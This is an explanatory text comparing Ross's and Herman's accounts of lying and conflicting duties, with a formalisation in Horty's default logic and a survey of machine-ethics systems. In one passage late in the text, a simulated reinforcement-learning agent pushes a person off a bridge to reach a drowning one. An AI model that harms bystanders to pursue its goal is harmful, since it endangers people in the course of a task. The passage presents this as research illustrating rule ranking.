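Ross would count the lie as an injury to the collector and a breach of the implicit promise to speak truthfully. He thinks people generally should not steal from one person to give alms to another, so an ordinary windfall for the stallholder would not justify the lie. But he also thinks harming someone can be right when the good "very substantially" outweighs the evil, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. If the stallholder needs the money for an operation that would save her life, Ross could well conclude that Nadia should lie.

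On Herman's early account, Nadia should not lie even then. Her reason is not self-interested, but on that account keeping one person alive never justifies violating another's agency. So the two theories differ on whether she should lie, and a larger benefit would not change that.

Herman's 2014 draft also rules the lie out, because telling the collector the truth would not defeat the purpose of truthfulness. The 2024 lecture is less clear, because the operation is urgent. If Herman accepted the lie because of that urgency, she would agree with Ross about what Nadia should do, and for much the same reason.

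### A promise broken for a rescue

The encyclopedia illustrates Ross's theory with the example of someone who has agreed to meet a friend for coffee and on the way passes an accident with several victims. She knows first aid and can keep them alive until the paramedics come, but only if she misses the meeting. Ross thinks she should help, because saving them matters more than keeping the promise.

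Herman would agree that the woman should help, but holds that promises have built-in conditions that cancel the obligation when someone's life is in danger. On this view, she does not have to compare her friend's disappointment with the victims' injuries. She should still ring her friend afterwards. Ross would say this is because the promise still counts, while Herman could say it is because she should go on treating her friend as someone with a say in their plans.

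The difference in explanation has little effect in smaller emergencies. Suppose the woman instead meets a cyclist with a flat tyre who will be an hour late for work without her help. No disaster or threat to life has cancelled the promise, so on Herman's later view the woman has to judge whether the cyclist's need is urgent enough to justify breaking it. On Ross's view she has to make almost the same judgment. Herman's built-in conditions therefore distinguish her view from Ross's mainly in cases where nobody disputes what to do.

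Ross also accepts that some promises lapse. Pickard-Cambridge imagined that Chuck has promised to replace a string on Peter's violin by four o'clock the next day, and that Peter then falls ill and can never play again. Ross replied that Chuck and Peter had both assumed the promise would not hold in those circumstances. The encyclopedia's objection is that a utilitarian can explain this assumption more easily, because replacing the string would no longer do any good. If a promise gives Peter authority over what Chuck does, as Herman suggests, Chuck should ask Peter whether he still wants the string replaced, since he may want to give the violin to his daughter.

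### Two equal claims

Suppose a pharmacist has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally, have the same prescription and arrived at the same time. On Ross's theory, neither choice has more in its favour, so he may give the dose to either patient. Herman's theory also allows this, because the patients' claims have the same standing and a presumption therefore does not help him choose between them.

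Herman's account does add to what the pharmacist should do before and after choosing. He should first talk to the patients, since one of them may be able to wait until morning. Herman thinks a duty can apply even when something prevents the agent from meeting it, so the other patient still has a claim afterwards, and the pharmacist should ring other pharmacies or order another dose. Herman relates her view to the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus's principle that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that duties conflict less often. By that principle, the pharmacy should probably keep more of the drug in stock.

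Ross can recommend all of this because it does good. But if the pharmacist silently tosses a coin and everything turns out well, Ross has little to object to, while Herman can say that the pharmacist failed to treat the patients as people with a say in what happened.

The verdicts may differ if the numbers are unequal. Suppose the same dose could save either one patient or two others who each need half of it. Ross's duty of beneficence is to produce as much good as possible, so it favours saving the two. Hill denies that the worth of persons can be added together. If Herman agrees, she needs another argument for saving the larger number. In her lecture, she rejects calculating advantages with people's lives but does not discuss a case like this one.

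### Herman's case against weighing reasons

Herman thinks the comparison with Ross starts from a mistaken picture of moral thought. On that picture, hunger is a reason to eat, a friend's depression is a reason to spend time with her, and people work out what they ought to do by adding up such reasons. Herman asks how the total can reliably favour keeping promises. Finding a promise burdensome, or having a better option, is not a sufficient reason to break it. Someone who adds up reasons has to explain why these considerations don't justify breaking the promise even when they are strong.

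She also asks where moral reasons get their strength. Hunger gives a person a reason to eat, and her need for food explains how strong that reason is. If she has accepted a dinner invitation, a social norm gives her a different reason to eat. But the reason not to betray a friend does not come from her own needs, and it should not depend on convention.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers another source. It holds roughly that acts are wrong if they violate principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Herman objects that Scanlon's method only compares options in pairs, so it can show that a deceitful promise is wrong but not what making a promise responsibly involves.

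Herman's last objection is about what happens after the agent has acted. Weighing gives a verdict on one act, and the agent then has to start again in new circumstances. For example, a patient may at first want her dentist to explain each step but later just want the appointment to be over. The dentist had a reason to talk earlier and has a reason to be quiet now, but Herman thinks this description leaves out what connects the two, which is that the dentist was giving the patient a say throughout.

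In *Kantian Commitments* (2022), Herman argues that contractualists are wrong to treat reasons as basic, and that doing so makes them drift towards consequentialism. Benjamin Sachs (2015) also rejects the usual order of explanation, arguing that moral requirements are the basis of moral reasons.

Ross's best reply is that he never proposed to weigh every kind of reason together. His prima facie duties mostly come from particular relations between people. In one of his examples, a dying man entrusts his property to someone who promises to pass it on to a third person, who knows nothing about the promise. Somebody else could make better use of the property, but Ross thinks it would be "outrageous" to give it to them instead. The promise explains both why the trustee has a strong reason not to do so and why a slightly better option doesn't justify breaking it.

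Ross can also answer the objection about time. The duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude all depend on what people have done before, so each act can change what an agent should do next. He would also deny that anyone can be as sure of the result of weighing as Herman wants. Herman's own account leaves Ruth unsure whether to protect Ana's privacy or tell the truth.

This answer is weaker on David Phillips's reading of Ross. Phillips thinks the duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude intensify the reasons people already have to benefit others. A promise to someone would then strengthen the reason to benefit that person but not supply a separate one. This reading brings Ross closer to the view that Herman criticises.

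Herman's argument is strongest on how people should treat one another while they act. Ross's theory can give the dentist a reason to talk to her patient, but efficiency, uniform procedures and her wish to avoid stress could outweigh it. Herman thinks the dentist has a duty to treat the patient as a participant, and that the clinic's convenience does not compete with this duty on equal terms. A follower of Ross could add a weighty duty of respect, but Ross's list does not contain one. The follower would have to derive this duty from non-maleficence or an implicit promise, and neither explains very well what is missing when a careful dentist works in silence.

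### Whether agency settles priorities

Even if Herman is right about the limits of weighing, she still has to say what an agent should do when duties compete. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* argues that her early account faces a dilemma. If perfect duties take priority over imperfect ones, then coercive violence is worse than other violence simply because it works through the victim's will, and even a fairly minor deception might be worse than a brutal assault. If perfect duties do not take priority, the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties no longer helps people decide what to do, such as whether feeding starving people matters more than reducing violence.

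Herman's later denial of any fixed order avoids the strange rankings but does not solve the second problem. She could reply that agents should ask what the value of rational agency requires. In *Moral Literacy* (2007), she uses this value to argue that people may put their own concerns, and those of people close to them, before the needs of strangers without weighing one against the other. For example, if someone needs an education to function effectively as an agent, the resources for it are not "available for distribution to others".

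Wilson objects that strangers can say the same about the food and shelter they need. Herman also treats many obligations to distant people as secondary, because their governments should have met their needs first. She says these obligations must fit with our primary ones. Wilson answers with a case like this. Sam has promised to support an elderly man but cannot, and the task falls to Mia. She inherited this obligation, but it may still be more important than her own plans. Wilson concludes that Herman has to compare the interests at stake after all.

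Wilson proposes his own ranking, based on Kant's distinction between moral health and moral prosperity. Moral health covers what people need to be capable of moral agency at all, such as food and the close relationships that keep them psychologically well. Moral prosperity covers what helps them exercise that agency more effectively, such as additional skills. Health comes before prosperity, whether the health is the agent's own or someone else's. If two needs concern health, the more urgent comes first, so a stranger's immediate need for food can take priority over an education the agent could postpone.

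Wilson accepts that this involves weighing but denies that it means adding up quantities of agency. A parent need not sacrifice her children's essential interests merely because doing so would save ten strangers. His ranking gives agents more guidance than Ross's pluralism does, but they still have to judge matters of degree, such as how urgent a need is or how central a relationship is to someone's life.

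Ryan Davis, in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, also tries to derive a priority from agency. He argues that not interfering with people's rational capacities matters more than helping them have those capacities. A weaker version of this priority would be only a presumption for cases of conflict. It would count against Nadia's lie, which interferes with the collector's judgment to help the stallholder. It gives Ruth less guidance, because both of her options arguably interfere with someone. Lying misleads her colleague, and telling him the truth takes away Ana's control over private information.

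The value of agency therefore gives Herman part of what she needs. It determines what agents should compare and excludes mere convenience, but it leaves open how Ruth should compare two threats to agency.

### Dancy, and Lance and Little

Dancy's particularism challenges both theories because it rests on holism, his view that the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Barrish (2018), in *The Shape of Ethics*, gives the example of a torturer who enjoys his work. Making someone happy usually counts in an act's favour, but the torturer's happiness seems to make his act worse.

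Dancy also distinguishes considerations that favour or oppose an act from those that affect other reasons. A "disabler" stops something from being a reason, and an "attenuator" weakens a reason. Herman says that the murderer's purpose takes his question outside the duty of truthfulness, so in her account that purpose works like a disabler. If Ross says that life matters more than honesty, he treats the reason against lying as outweighed rather than disabled.

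Holism threatens Ross's view more than Herman's. Ross can accept that truthfulness sometimes does not count, because he derives it from other duties, but he needs the five basic duties to count wherever they apply. Herman needs to claim only that agents should start with lying ruled out, which could be true even if lying is sometimes unobjectionable. But she has to explain why they should start there. Barrish thinks holism treats giving to charity and the colour of one's shoelaces alike, since either could matter or not depending on the context. If that is right, it is hard to see why lying should need a justification when wearing brown shoelaces does not.

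Mark Lance and Margaret Little offer a way to explain this without exceptionless principles. They accept that moral generalizations have exceptions that nobody can list in full. But they argue that some of these generalizations describe what happens in privileged conditions, and that the exceptions make sense as departures from those conditions. "Struck matches light" is a useful truth even though wet matches don't light. Similarly, bluffing at cards is an exception to the generalization that lying is wrong.

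Lance and Little think a particularist who gives up such generalizations makes the connection between honesty and goodness look accidental. Barrish finds this unfair, because calling an act honest already partly evaluates it.

Their view is closer to Herman's later account than to Ross's. If the householder understands what makes truthfulness valuable in ordinary conversation, he can see that talking to a murderer is different. This explanation is also awkward for Herman, because someone could accept all of it without being a Kantian.

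A generalization about normal conditions still differs from a presumption. Suppose Ruth cannot tell whether the man on the phone is Ana's violent former husband or a customer. If she knows only that lying is wrong in normal conversations, she still doesn't know what to do, because she is unsure whether this one is normal. Under a presumption against lying, she should not lie unless her suspicion is a sufficient reason to. Herman can also explain why ordinary conversation is the privileged case, since it is where free and equal people can reason together.

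### Reasons that can never rebut a presumption

The theories would differ most clearly if some reasons could never rebut a presumption, however weighty they were. Herman's candidate is self-interest. According to McNaughton, Ross was inclined in 1930 to think that people have a duty to give themselves pleasure, which we rarely mention because nobody needs reminding of it. If Ross was right, the borrower's own benefit counts in favour of a false promise, and a large enough benefit could justify making it. Herman denies that a benefit to the borrower of any size could do so.

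Adding a selfish reason to a moral one is a test that does not need an enormous benefit. Suppose protecting Ana's privacy is almost, but not quite, a sufficient reason for Ruth to lie. Someone then offers Ruth £500 to tell the same lie. If her own benefit has any moral weight, the money could make the lie right, whereas for Herman it adds nothing to the justification for lying.

A follower of Ross could avoid this result by denying that an agent's own pleasure has moral weight. He would then need to explain why the agent's pleasure does not count when everyone else's does. Herman has an explanation, because deceiving people for self-interest is what failed the universalization test.

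Her exclusion also has a weakness. According to Wilson, Herman's 2007 book brings people's own happiness into morality through the duty to perfect themselves, so a borrower who wants money for his education could say that he is acting on a moral reason. Herman's early limit on meeting true needs would still stop him, but her later rejection of fixed priorities makes it uncertain whether she can keep it.

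Herman could instead exclude reasons according to how they involve the person being deceived. The borrower, Nadia, and the woman who needs money for her friend's operation all use someone's false belief to get something from him. The householder, and Ruth when Ana's former husband calls, are trying to stop someone from attacking another person. On this proposal, no benefit, to the deceiver or to anyone else, could justify deceiving people to get something from them.

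Ross could agree with most of these verdicts when the stakes are moderate, but not at all stakes, because he thinks a great enough good can justify a lie. The theories would then differ in practice, but Herman would also be committed to saying that nobody may trick a millionaire out of £100 to save a thousand lives. Many people would find Ross more believable about that case.

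## How a rebuttable presumption can be written in a formal logic

If excluding a reason is the same as giving it very little weight, then Herman's view is close to a version of Ross's. A formal logic is useful for checking whether the two are the same, because we have to write down every rule and ranking that a conclusion depends on before we can draw it.

### Default rules

Ordinary logic has no rebuttable rules. If "all lies are wrong" and "this is a lie" are premises, it follows that this is wrong, and no further premise can remove that conclusion. Everyday reasoning is often nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can lead us to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, but withdraws that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin.

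In 1980 the logician Raymond Reiter introduced default logic to represent this kind of reasoning. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) explains that a default rule has a prerequisite, one or more "justifications" and a consequent. If the prerequisite is true and each justification is consistent with what the reasoner already believes, she may infer the consequent. For example, if Tweety is a bird and nothing she believes rules out that Tweety flies, she may conclude that Tweety flies.

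This closely resembles Ullmann-Margalit's rebuttal clause. The reasoner can conclude that Tweety flies without first proving that Tweety is not a penguin. She would need that proof if she wrote the exceptions into the rule itself, as some Kantians write them into the description of a maxim, because she can't apply "birds that are not penguins fly" to Tweety until she knows that Tweety is not a penguin.

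An extension is a set of conclusions that a reasoner reaches by applying the rules until they yield nothing new. The same rules can produce more than one extension. In the standard example, Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are by default pacifists and Republicans by default are not, one extension includes the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist and another includes the conclusion that he was not. Ranking the rules can settle such conflicts.

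### Horty's theory of reasons

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, turned default logic into a theory of how reasons support conclusions. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, writes a default as *X* → *Y* and sorts defaults by what the reasoner has accepted so far, which means the facts plus the conclusions of the defaults she is relying on:

- A default is triggered if its premise follows from what she has accepted. The premise is then a reason for the conclusion.
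- It is conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from what she has accepted.
- It is defeated if a stronger triggered default supports the opposite conclusion.
- It is excluded if she has accepted a statement of the form Out(*rule*), which takes that rule out of consideration. An excluded default cannot be triggered.

A default is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. Relying on one default can trigger, defeat or exclude another, so the reasoner needs a set containing exactly the defaults that are binding when she relies on that set. Horty adds a safeguard against circular reasoning, since a rule such as "if *A*, conclude *A*" would otherwise support itself.

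Horty represents undercutting as exclusion. In his version of Pollock's example, a drug that makes everything look red replaces the red lamp, and it excludes an object's red appearance as a reason to believe it is red. An antidote would exclude the rule about the drug, so the appearance would count as a reason again.

Horty takes his practical example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school, and has promised to consider only his son's interests. The school offers a good education, but choosing it would undermine public education. Colin's promise excludes the harm to public education as a reason, although that harm may matter a great deal. Herman treats self-interest in much the same way when someone is thinking of deceiving another person.

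### Three encodings of the murderer case

Neither Horty nor Herman gives the three encodings that follow, which are this reference's own illustration. They use these letters:

- *D*: telling the man at the door that the friend isn't here would deceive him.
- *F*: the friend will be killed unless the householder says it.
- *M*: the man wants the truth in order to do wrong.
- *L*: the householder tells the lie. As a conclusion, *L* means that he ought to, and ¬*L* that he ought not to.

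The strict encoding makes the ban an ordinary implication:

1. *D* (fact)
2. *D* implies ¬*L* (strict rule)
3. ¬*L* (from 1 and 2)

Adding *F* and *M* changes nothing, because lines 1 and 2 are still there. Adding a default *F* → *L* would treat only imperfect duties as defeasible, but ¬*L* already follows from the facts and the strict rule, so the default would always be conflicted.

If the duty to save the friend were also strict, the premises would imply both *L* and ¬*L*, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. *Normative conflicts in deontic logic* (Maksimović, 2025) discusses the widely held view that moral dilemmas can trivialise a set of principles in this way in standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation.

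In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) show how two conflicting obligations can seem to imply an absurd one. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. Meeting him entails meeting him or throwing him into a canal, so it seems you ought to do one or the other. But you ought not to meet him, so you ought to throw him into the canal.

The Rossian encoding has two defaults. Honesty is the rule *D* → ¬*L*, and Rescue is the rule *F* → *L*. Rescue ranks higher.

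1. *D* and *F* (facts)
2. *D* triggers Honesty, and *F* triggers Rescue.
3. Rescue is stronger and supports the opposite conclusion, so it defeats Honesty.
4. No stronger rule opposes Rescue, so Rescue is binding.
5. *L*

The presumptive encoding keeps Honesty and adds a default called Misuse, *M* → Out(Honesty). This follows Herman's 2014 draft, which puts the conversation with the murderer outside the scope of truthfulness.

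1. *D* and *M* (facts)
2. *M* triggers Misuse, and nothing opposes it.
3. Out(Honesty)
4. Honesty is excluded, so *D* no longer triggers it.
5. Neither *L* nor ¬*L* follows.

Without *M*, Honesty is binding and ¬*L* follows, so adding *M* withdraws the ban on lying. It does not create a duty to lie, which fits the idea that a successful rebuttal only makes lying an option.

Whether he may now lie depends on a further assumption about acts that no rule covers. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) distinguishes "permissive closure", where actions are permissible by default, from "prohibitive closure", where they are impermissible by default. It recommends the first for simple acts such as walking and the second for sensitive ones such as sharing a user's information. The householder may lie under permissive closure, but under prohibitive closure he still needs a rule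 that allows it, and removing Honesty does not supply one. The encodings here assume permissive closure.

The presumptive encoding also needs Rescue to produce a duty to lie. Herman's early essays deny that keeping someone alive can justify violating another person's agency, so Rescue should rank below Honesty, the reverse of the Rossian ranking. *M* still excludes Honesty, so Honesty cannot defeat anything. Rescue is therefore binding, and *L* follows. Both encodings now imply that the householder ought to lie, despite their opposite rankings.

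### Changing the facts

Suppose someone will also pay the householder £500 to send the man away. Let *G* be the fact that the lie would earn the householder money, and let Gain be the default *G* → *L*. The Rossian encoding ranks Gain below Honesty, so Honesty defeats Gain. Rescue defeats Honesty, but in Horty's definition a defeated rule can still defeat a weaker one. The conclusion is still *L*, and it rests on Rescue alone.

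The presumptive encoding needs another rule to express Herman's exclusion of self-interest. This rule, No Profit, is *D* → Out(Gain), and it works like Colin's promise. The conclusion is again *L*, and again the money does not support it.

Now suppose the threat proves false. The man is an unpaid creditor who means no harm, so *F* and *M* are no longer among the facts, but the £500 is still on offer. In the Rossian encoding:

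1. *D* and *G* (facts)
2. *D* triggers Honesty, and *G* triggers Gain.
3. Honesty ranks higher and defeats Gain.
4. ¬*L*

If the offer were large enough for Gain to rank above Honesty, line 3 would be reversed and the householder ought to lie. In the presumptive encoding, the size of the offer makes no difference:

1. *D* and *G* (facts)
2. *D* triggers Honesty and No Profit.
3. Out(Gain)
4. Gain is excluded, so nothing opposes Honesty.
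5. ¬*L*

Suppose the man is a murderer, but the friend is out of danger, having left by the back door and boarded a train. The premise of Rescue isn't satisfied, so in the Rossian encoding Honesty is binding and the householder must not lie. In the presumptive encoding, the man's purpose still excludes Honesty, so the householder may lie but doesn't have to.

Or suppose an innocent neighbour asks where the friend is, and will repeat the answer to the murderer without knowing what he plans. The lie would still save the friend. In the Rossian encoding, Rescue again defeats Honesty. In the presumptive encoding, nothing triggers Misuse because the neighbour intends no wrong, so Honesty, which outranks Rescue, forbids the lie. Many readers will think the Rossian answer is better here, and Herman's 2024 lecture, which drops the fixed order, might allow that answer.

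| Facts besides *D* | Strict | Rossian | Presumptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Murderer, friend in danger (*F*, *M*) | Forbidden | Required | Required |
| The same, with payment (*F*, *M*, *G*) | Forbidden | Required | Required |
| Creditor, with payment (*G*) | Forbidden | Depends on the sum | Forbidden |
| Murderer, friend already safe (*M*) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
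| Innocent neighbour, friend in danger (*F*) | Forbidden | Required | Forbidden |

### Whether exclusion is just a very low weight

Many philosophers think that excluding a reason means reducing its weight to nothing. Horty lists Dancy among them, and once held a similar view, on which a default is excluded when its priority falls below a threshold. If that were right, the presumptive encoding would be a Rossian one with unusual weights.

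Horty objects that the threshold would also have to exclude every weaker reason. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should still obey the captain's order, even though it ranks below the major's. In the presumptive encoding, Rescue likewise ranks below Honesty but still applies when Misuse excludes Honesty.

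Horty admits that excluding one reason should sometimes exclude weaker ones too. If a third mathematician says that the second is too unreliable to trust, you should also stop trusting the first, who is even less reliable. Horty handles these cases with an optional rule that excludes any reason weaker than an excluded one.

A follower of Ross could try to imitate exclusion by letting the ranking depend on the circumstances. Horty's logic permits this, because the conclusion of a default can itself be a ranking. Suppose Rescue outranks Honesty if the man wants to do wrong, and otherwise Honesty outranks Rescue. This gives the same answers as the presumption for the murderer whose victim is inside and for the innocent neighbour. It fails when the friend is safely on the train, because no reason is left to outrank Honesty and the lie stays forbidden however the two rules are ranked.

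This shows that excluding differs from outweighing, but Ross can use both. His idea of an implicit agreement to speak truthfully could give him something like Misuse. He would find No Profit harder to accept if an agent's own pleasure has moral weight.

The Rossian encoding also leaves out Ross's view that several small reasons can add up, because the ranks of Horty's defaults cannot be added. Nair and Horty illustrate the problem with a man called Max, who has been invited to an inconvenient wedding. The inconvenience outranks the pleasure of seeing either his aunt Olive or his aunt Petunia alone, but he would go to see both. To get this result, the encoding needs a third rule about both aunts, with its own rank. Nair and Horty know of no successful account of how that rank should depend on the ranks of the two single-aunt rules.

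The same gap affects the case in which Ruth's wish to protect Ana's privacy is almost enough to justify a lie and someone then offers her £500. In the Rossian encoding, Honesty overrides privacy and money separately, and the two don't combine unless someone writes a rule for the combination. Because that would be a separate rule from Gain, Herman would have to exclude not only Gain but any rule that uses the money to make up for what the moral reason lacks.

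### What the householder owes afterwards

The two encodings also differ on whether the householder has a reason not to lie, even when both imply that he should lie. In the Rossian encoding, Honesty is triggered and defeated, so the fact that he would deceive the man remains a reason against lying. In the presumptive encoding, Honesty is excluded, so that fact is not a reason in this case, although the general rule remains in the theory. Horty's paper *Reasons as Defaults* applies this treatment of exclusion to Dancy's argument from holism. With exclusion, a fact can be a reason in one case and not in another without any change in the rules.

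A further rule could require anyone who acts against a triggered default to make amends to the person affected. The householder would then owe the murderer amends in the Rossian encoding, which is hard to believe, but not in the presumptive encoding. But excluding Honesty gives the wrong answer when Ruth lies to a colleague who is merely curious. Herman calls this lie a violation, so the requirement of truthfulness must still count against it. A formal version of Herman's later account therefore needs privacy to defeat Honesty in Ruth's case and Misuse to exclude it in the householder's.

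Logicians have a related problem with duties that arise only when someone has broken another duty. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses the example of a manager who ought to review a budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval, and if she doesn't, she ought not to submit it. The system requires obligations to be consistent with the facts, so once she has failed to review the budget, the rule that she ought to review it no longer yields an obligation, and she is left with the duty not to submit it.

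That is sensible advice about what to do next, but it leaves out that she has failed to do something. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) includes a logic that separates what ideally ought to be the case from what ought to be done after a violation. An account of the moral remainder needs both, since Sam may be right to spend Saturday with his mother and still have let Mia down.

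### Which facts go in

All the conclusions in the table follow from four letters that somebody chose. The householder could not have learned from the logic to ask about the man's purpose. Nair and Horty accept this limit, comparing a logic of reasons with ordinary logic, which does not determine which propositions are true. For Herman, the knowledge of what to ask comes from the rules of moral salience, and an encoding can begin only after someone has used them to identify the morally relevant features.

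Researchers who test language models face the same difficulty. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) calls it the feature problem and argues that no general method exists for identifying the morally relevant features of a situation. Tests usually cover only the features their designers thought of.

Some recent evidence is more encouraging. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases and asked them to list the relevant features. They then added distractions, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The models often listed a different number of features, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

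This shows that the models are hard to distract, but not that the lists are complete, because a model that always overlooked the same thing would also be stable. A man who learned as a child to ignore servants' feelings would do well on such a test. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with human answers to show that models do well on the cases without distractions.

A stable list of features does not guarantee a stable verdict either. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant negative material made models choose actions that were less moral and disapprove more of other people's behaviour. A model could name the right features with and without that material and still weigh them differently.

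### Where the rankings come from

Horty names four sources of priority: specificity, reliability, authority and our own reasoning. A rule about penguins beats a rule about birds because it is more specific, and a colonel's order beats a major's because of his authority. None of the first three ranks honesty against a friend's life. That leaves reasoning, which Horty can represent with defaults that rank other defaults, but these may conflict and need ranking too. The logic can carry out the reasoning once someone supplies the rules, but the Kantian claim that the rules should protect rational agency has to come from outside the logic.

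Some reasons may have no ranking. Nair and Horty mention Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Two unranked defaults give two extensions here, and Horty considers several responses, such as picking one extension or accepting only what both have in common. A presumption would break the tie, but someone has to decide which side it favours.

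Applied work takes the ranking of rules as an input. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) writes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions that can be overridden. A theory in this logic consists of facts, strict and defeasible rules, and a relation that specifies which rule prevails when two conflict.

A simulation shows how much can depend on that relation. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built an agent on Horty's logic and had it deliver a package across a narrow bridge. The agent learned a default against pushing people off the bridge and another for rescuing anyone in the water, and it learned to rank rescue higher. When someone on the bridge blocked its way to a drowning person, it pushed the person on the bridge into the river and then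 carried out the rescue. A second agent, which learned from outcomes instead, waited for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time.

Dargasz defends the fixed ranking because the second agent exploited the simulation's drowning time, which a real rescuer would not know. But she also thinks the chances of success should, in principle, be able to affect which duty comes first. The first agent could not consider those chances. The encodings have the same problem with a householder who thinks the man is probably a murderer, since they either accept *M* as a fact or leave it out.

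### Who decides that a rule is out

Logicians disagree about how strong the grounds for excluding a default must be. In Horty's theory, a weak default can exclude a strong one that it could never defeat. Pollock's theory does not allow this. Horty replies that the law applies different standards of evidence, and tentatively suggests that a default could be protected by adding to its conclusion that it is not excluded. In the householder's case, Horty's theory could let a slight suspicion exclude Honesty. A Kantian who wants a real burden of proof should probably side with Pollock or protect the rule as Horty suggests.

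It can also be unclear whether a case involves exclusion at all. Farjami and colleagues used language models to turn moral explanations into formal proofs, which a computer program then checked. In one example, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Her refusal would normally be a reason not to treat her, but she is too confused to make an autonomous decision, so the reason is undercut. When the first proof failed, GPT-4o repaired the explanation differently depending on the logic. In one logic, it wrote that the duty to treat her "takes precedence". In another, it added an "unless" clause to the rule about refusals, and in a third, it wrote that such a refusal is not a valid reason.

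These repairs correspond to weighing, listing exceptions and excluding. Farjami and colleagues give a verdict for only one patient, so we can't tell from it which repair is right. The choice would matter for another patient who is confused but whom the treatment would help only a little. If the duty to treat takes precedence because it saves a life, her refusal might stand. If her refusal is not a valid reason, it doesn't count against treating her, however small the benefit.

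Designers of artificial agents usually leave the decision to somebody outside the logic. Dargasz's agent learns its rules from a "moral judge", but she leaves open what counts as a good reason and who should have the authority to judge. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Moral Advisor" that has the final say on moral questions and could be a user, a committee of experts or a written constitution.

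Herman offers a standard instead of an authority, which is that a rule does not apply when following it would defeat the value behind it. But someone still has to apply the standard. *M* stands for the claim that the man wants the truth in order to do wrong. That claim is already a moral judgment, and the householder has to make it before he can use the logic to conclude anything about his lie.

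## What the presumption reading would permit a machine to do

A programmer who gives a machine a rule against lying has already decided that lying needs a justification. Some researchers would rather have the machine derive this from the universalization test, so that nobody has to list its moral rules in advance. Their systems implement parts of the presumption reading but leave some of the hardest judgments to people.

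### Why a Kantian machine needs more than consistency

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considers three ways a machine might apply the categorical imperative. It could check a maxim for mere consistency and deduce what to do directly from the facts. It could use commonsense practical reasoning, for which Powers turns to nonmonotonic logic. Or it could look for coherence, using something like belief revision, the logic of changing a set of beliefs when a new belief conflicts with it.

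The consistency check is the simplest, but in *Deontological Machine Ethics* Powers warns that it may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The borrower's maxim doesn't obviously do so, and a machine can find the contradiction only if it also knows something about lenders, such as that they refuse people whose promises they don't believe. That is usually true, but a mother may lend to her son even if she doesn't believe his promise. In ordinary logic, the machine would have to treat the generalization as exceptionless or list every exception. With nonmonotonic reasoning, it can conclude that the lender will refuse, and withdraw that conclusion when it learns that she is the borrower's mother.

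This is a good reason to use nonmonotonic logic for facts about lenders, but it doesn't show that moral principles have exceptions. A machine could reason this way about what people believe and still treat every false promise as wrong.

### Singh's proofs about lies, jokes and the murderer

Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) implements the universalization test in Isabelle, a program that can check and search for proofs. In the underlying logic, each obligation is relative to a context, so it can lapse when the context changes. Singh offers this as an answer to Powers's point about nonmonotonic reasoning.

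A maxim in this system consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. The test has three parts:

1. To will a maxim is to do the act whenever the circumstances hold.
2. A maxim is effective if the goal comes about when the agent wills the maxim, and not otherwise.
3. If a maxim is not effective when everyone wills it, the agent may not act on it.

Singh had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", because applying the test to them made the logic inconsistent. Singh found no discussion of this restriction in earlier work on Kant, and presents it as an example of what philosophers can learn from programming a theory.

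Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formal system behaves as Kantian ethics should. One requires that obligations never contradict each other, and another that the system can prohibit natural acts such as killing, which would still be possible if everyone did them. The underlying logic alone passed none, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two, and Singh's system passed all eight. But Singh checked the system against these tests while building it, so the perfect score is better evidence that it does what Singh intended than that it would judge an unfamiliar case well.

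Singh then used the system to distinguish lies from jokes. Singh defines a lie as a falsehood told for a goal that requires somebody to believe it. The proof assumes that nobody will believe a certain falsehood if everyone utters it. Liars couldn't achieve their goal if everybody lied, so the system prohibits lying. A joker also utters a falsehood but doesn't need anyone to believe it, so the system permits the joke. Herman's account also requires a machine to distinguish between two people who do the same thing for different reasons.

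For the murderer at the door, Singh follows Korsgaard in assuming that the murderer hides his purpose, so the householder is lying to a liar. The system proves that this lie is permissible. But Singh notes in a comment on the proof that it doesn't use the commonsense assumptions, which are too weak to prohibit lying to a liar. Those assumptions include everything about what the murderer would believe if all householders lied, which is the main point of Korsgaard's argument.

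The proof about the murderer also leaves out the assumption about trust that Singh used to prohibit lying. The householder's maxim fits Singh's definition of a lie, since it protects his friend only if the murderer believes him. If we put the assumption back, the system should prohibit his lie too. So the exception for the householder seems to come from Singh's choice of premises rather than from anything the program derived about murderers.

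### Olson's false promise

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a logic in which a maxim consists only of an action and a purpose. Olson leaves out circumstances because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. The purpose is still enough to distinguish a woman who stabs a rival to get a job from a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life.

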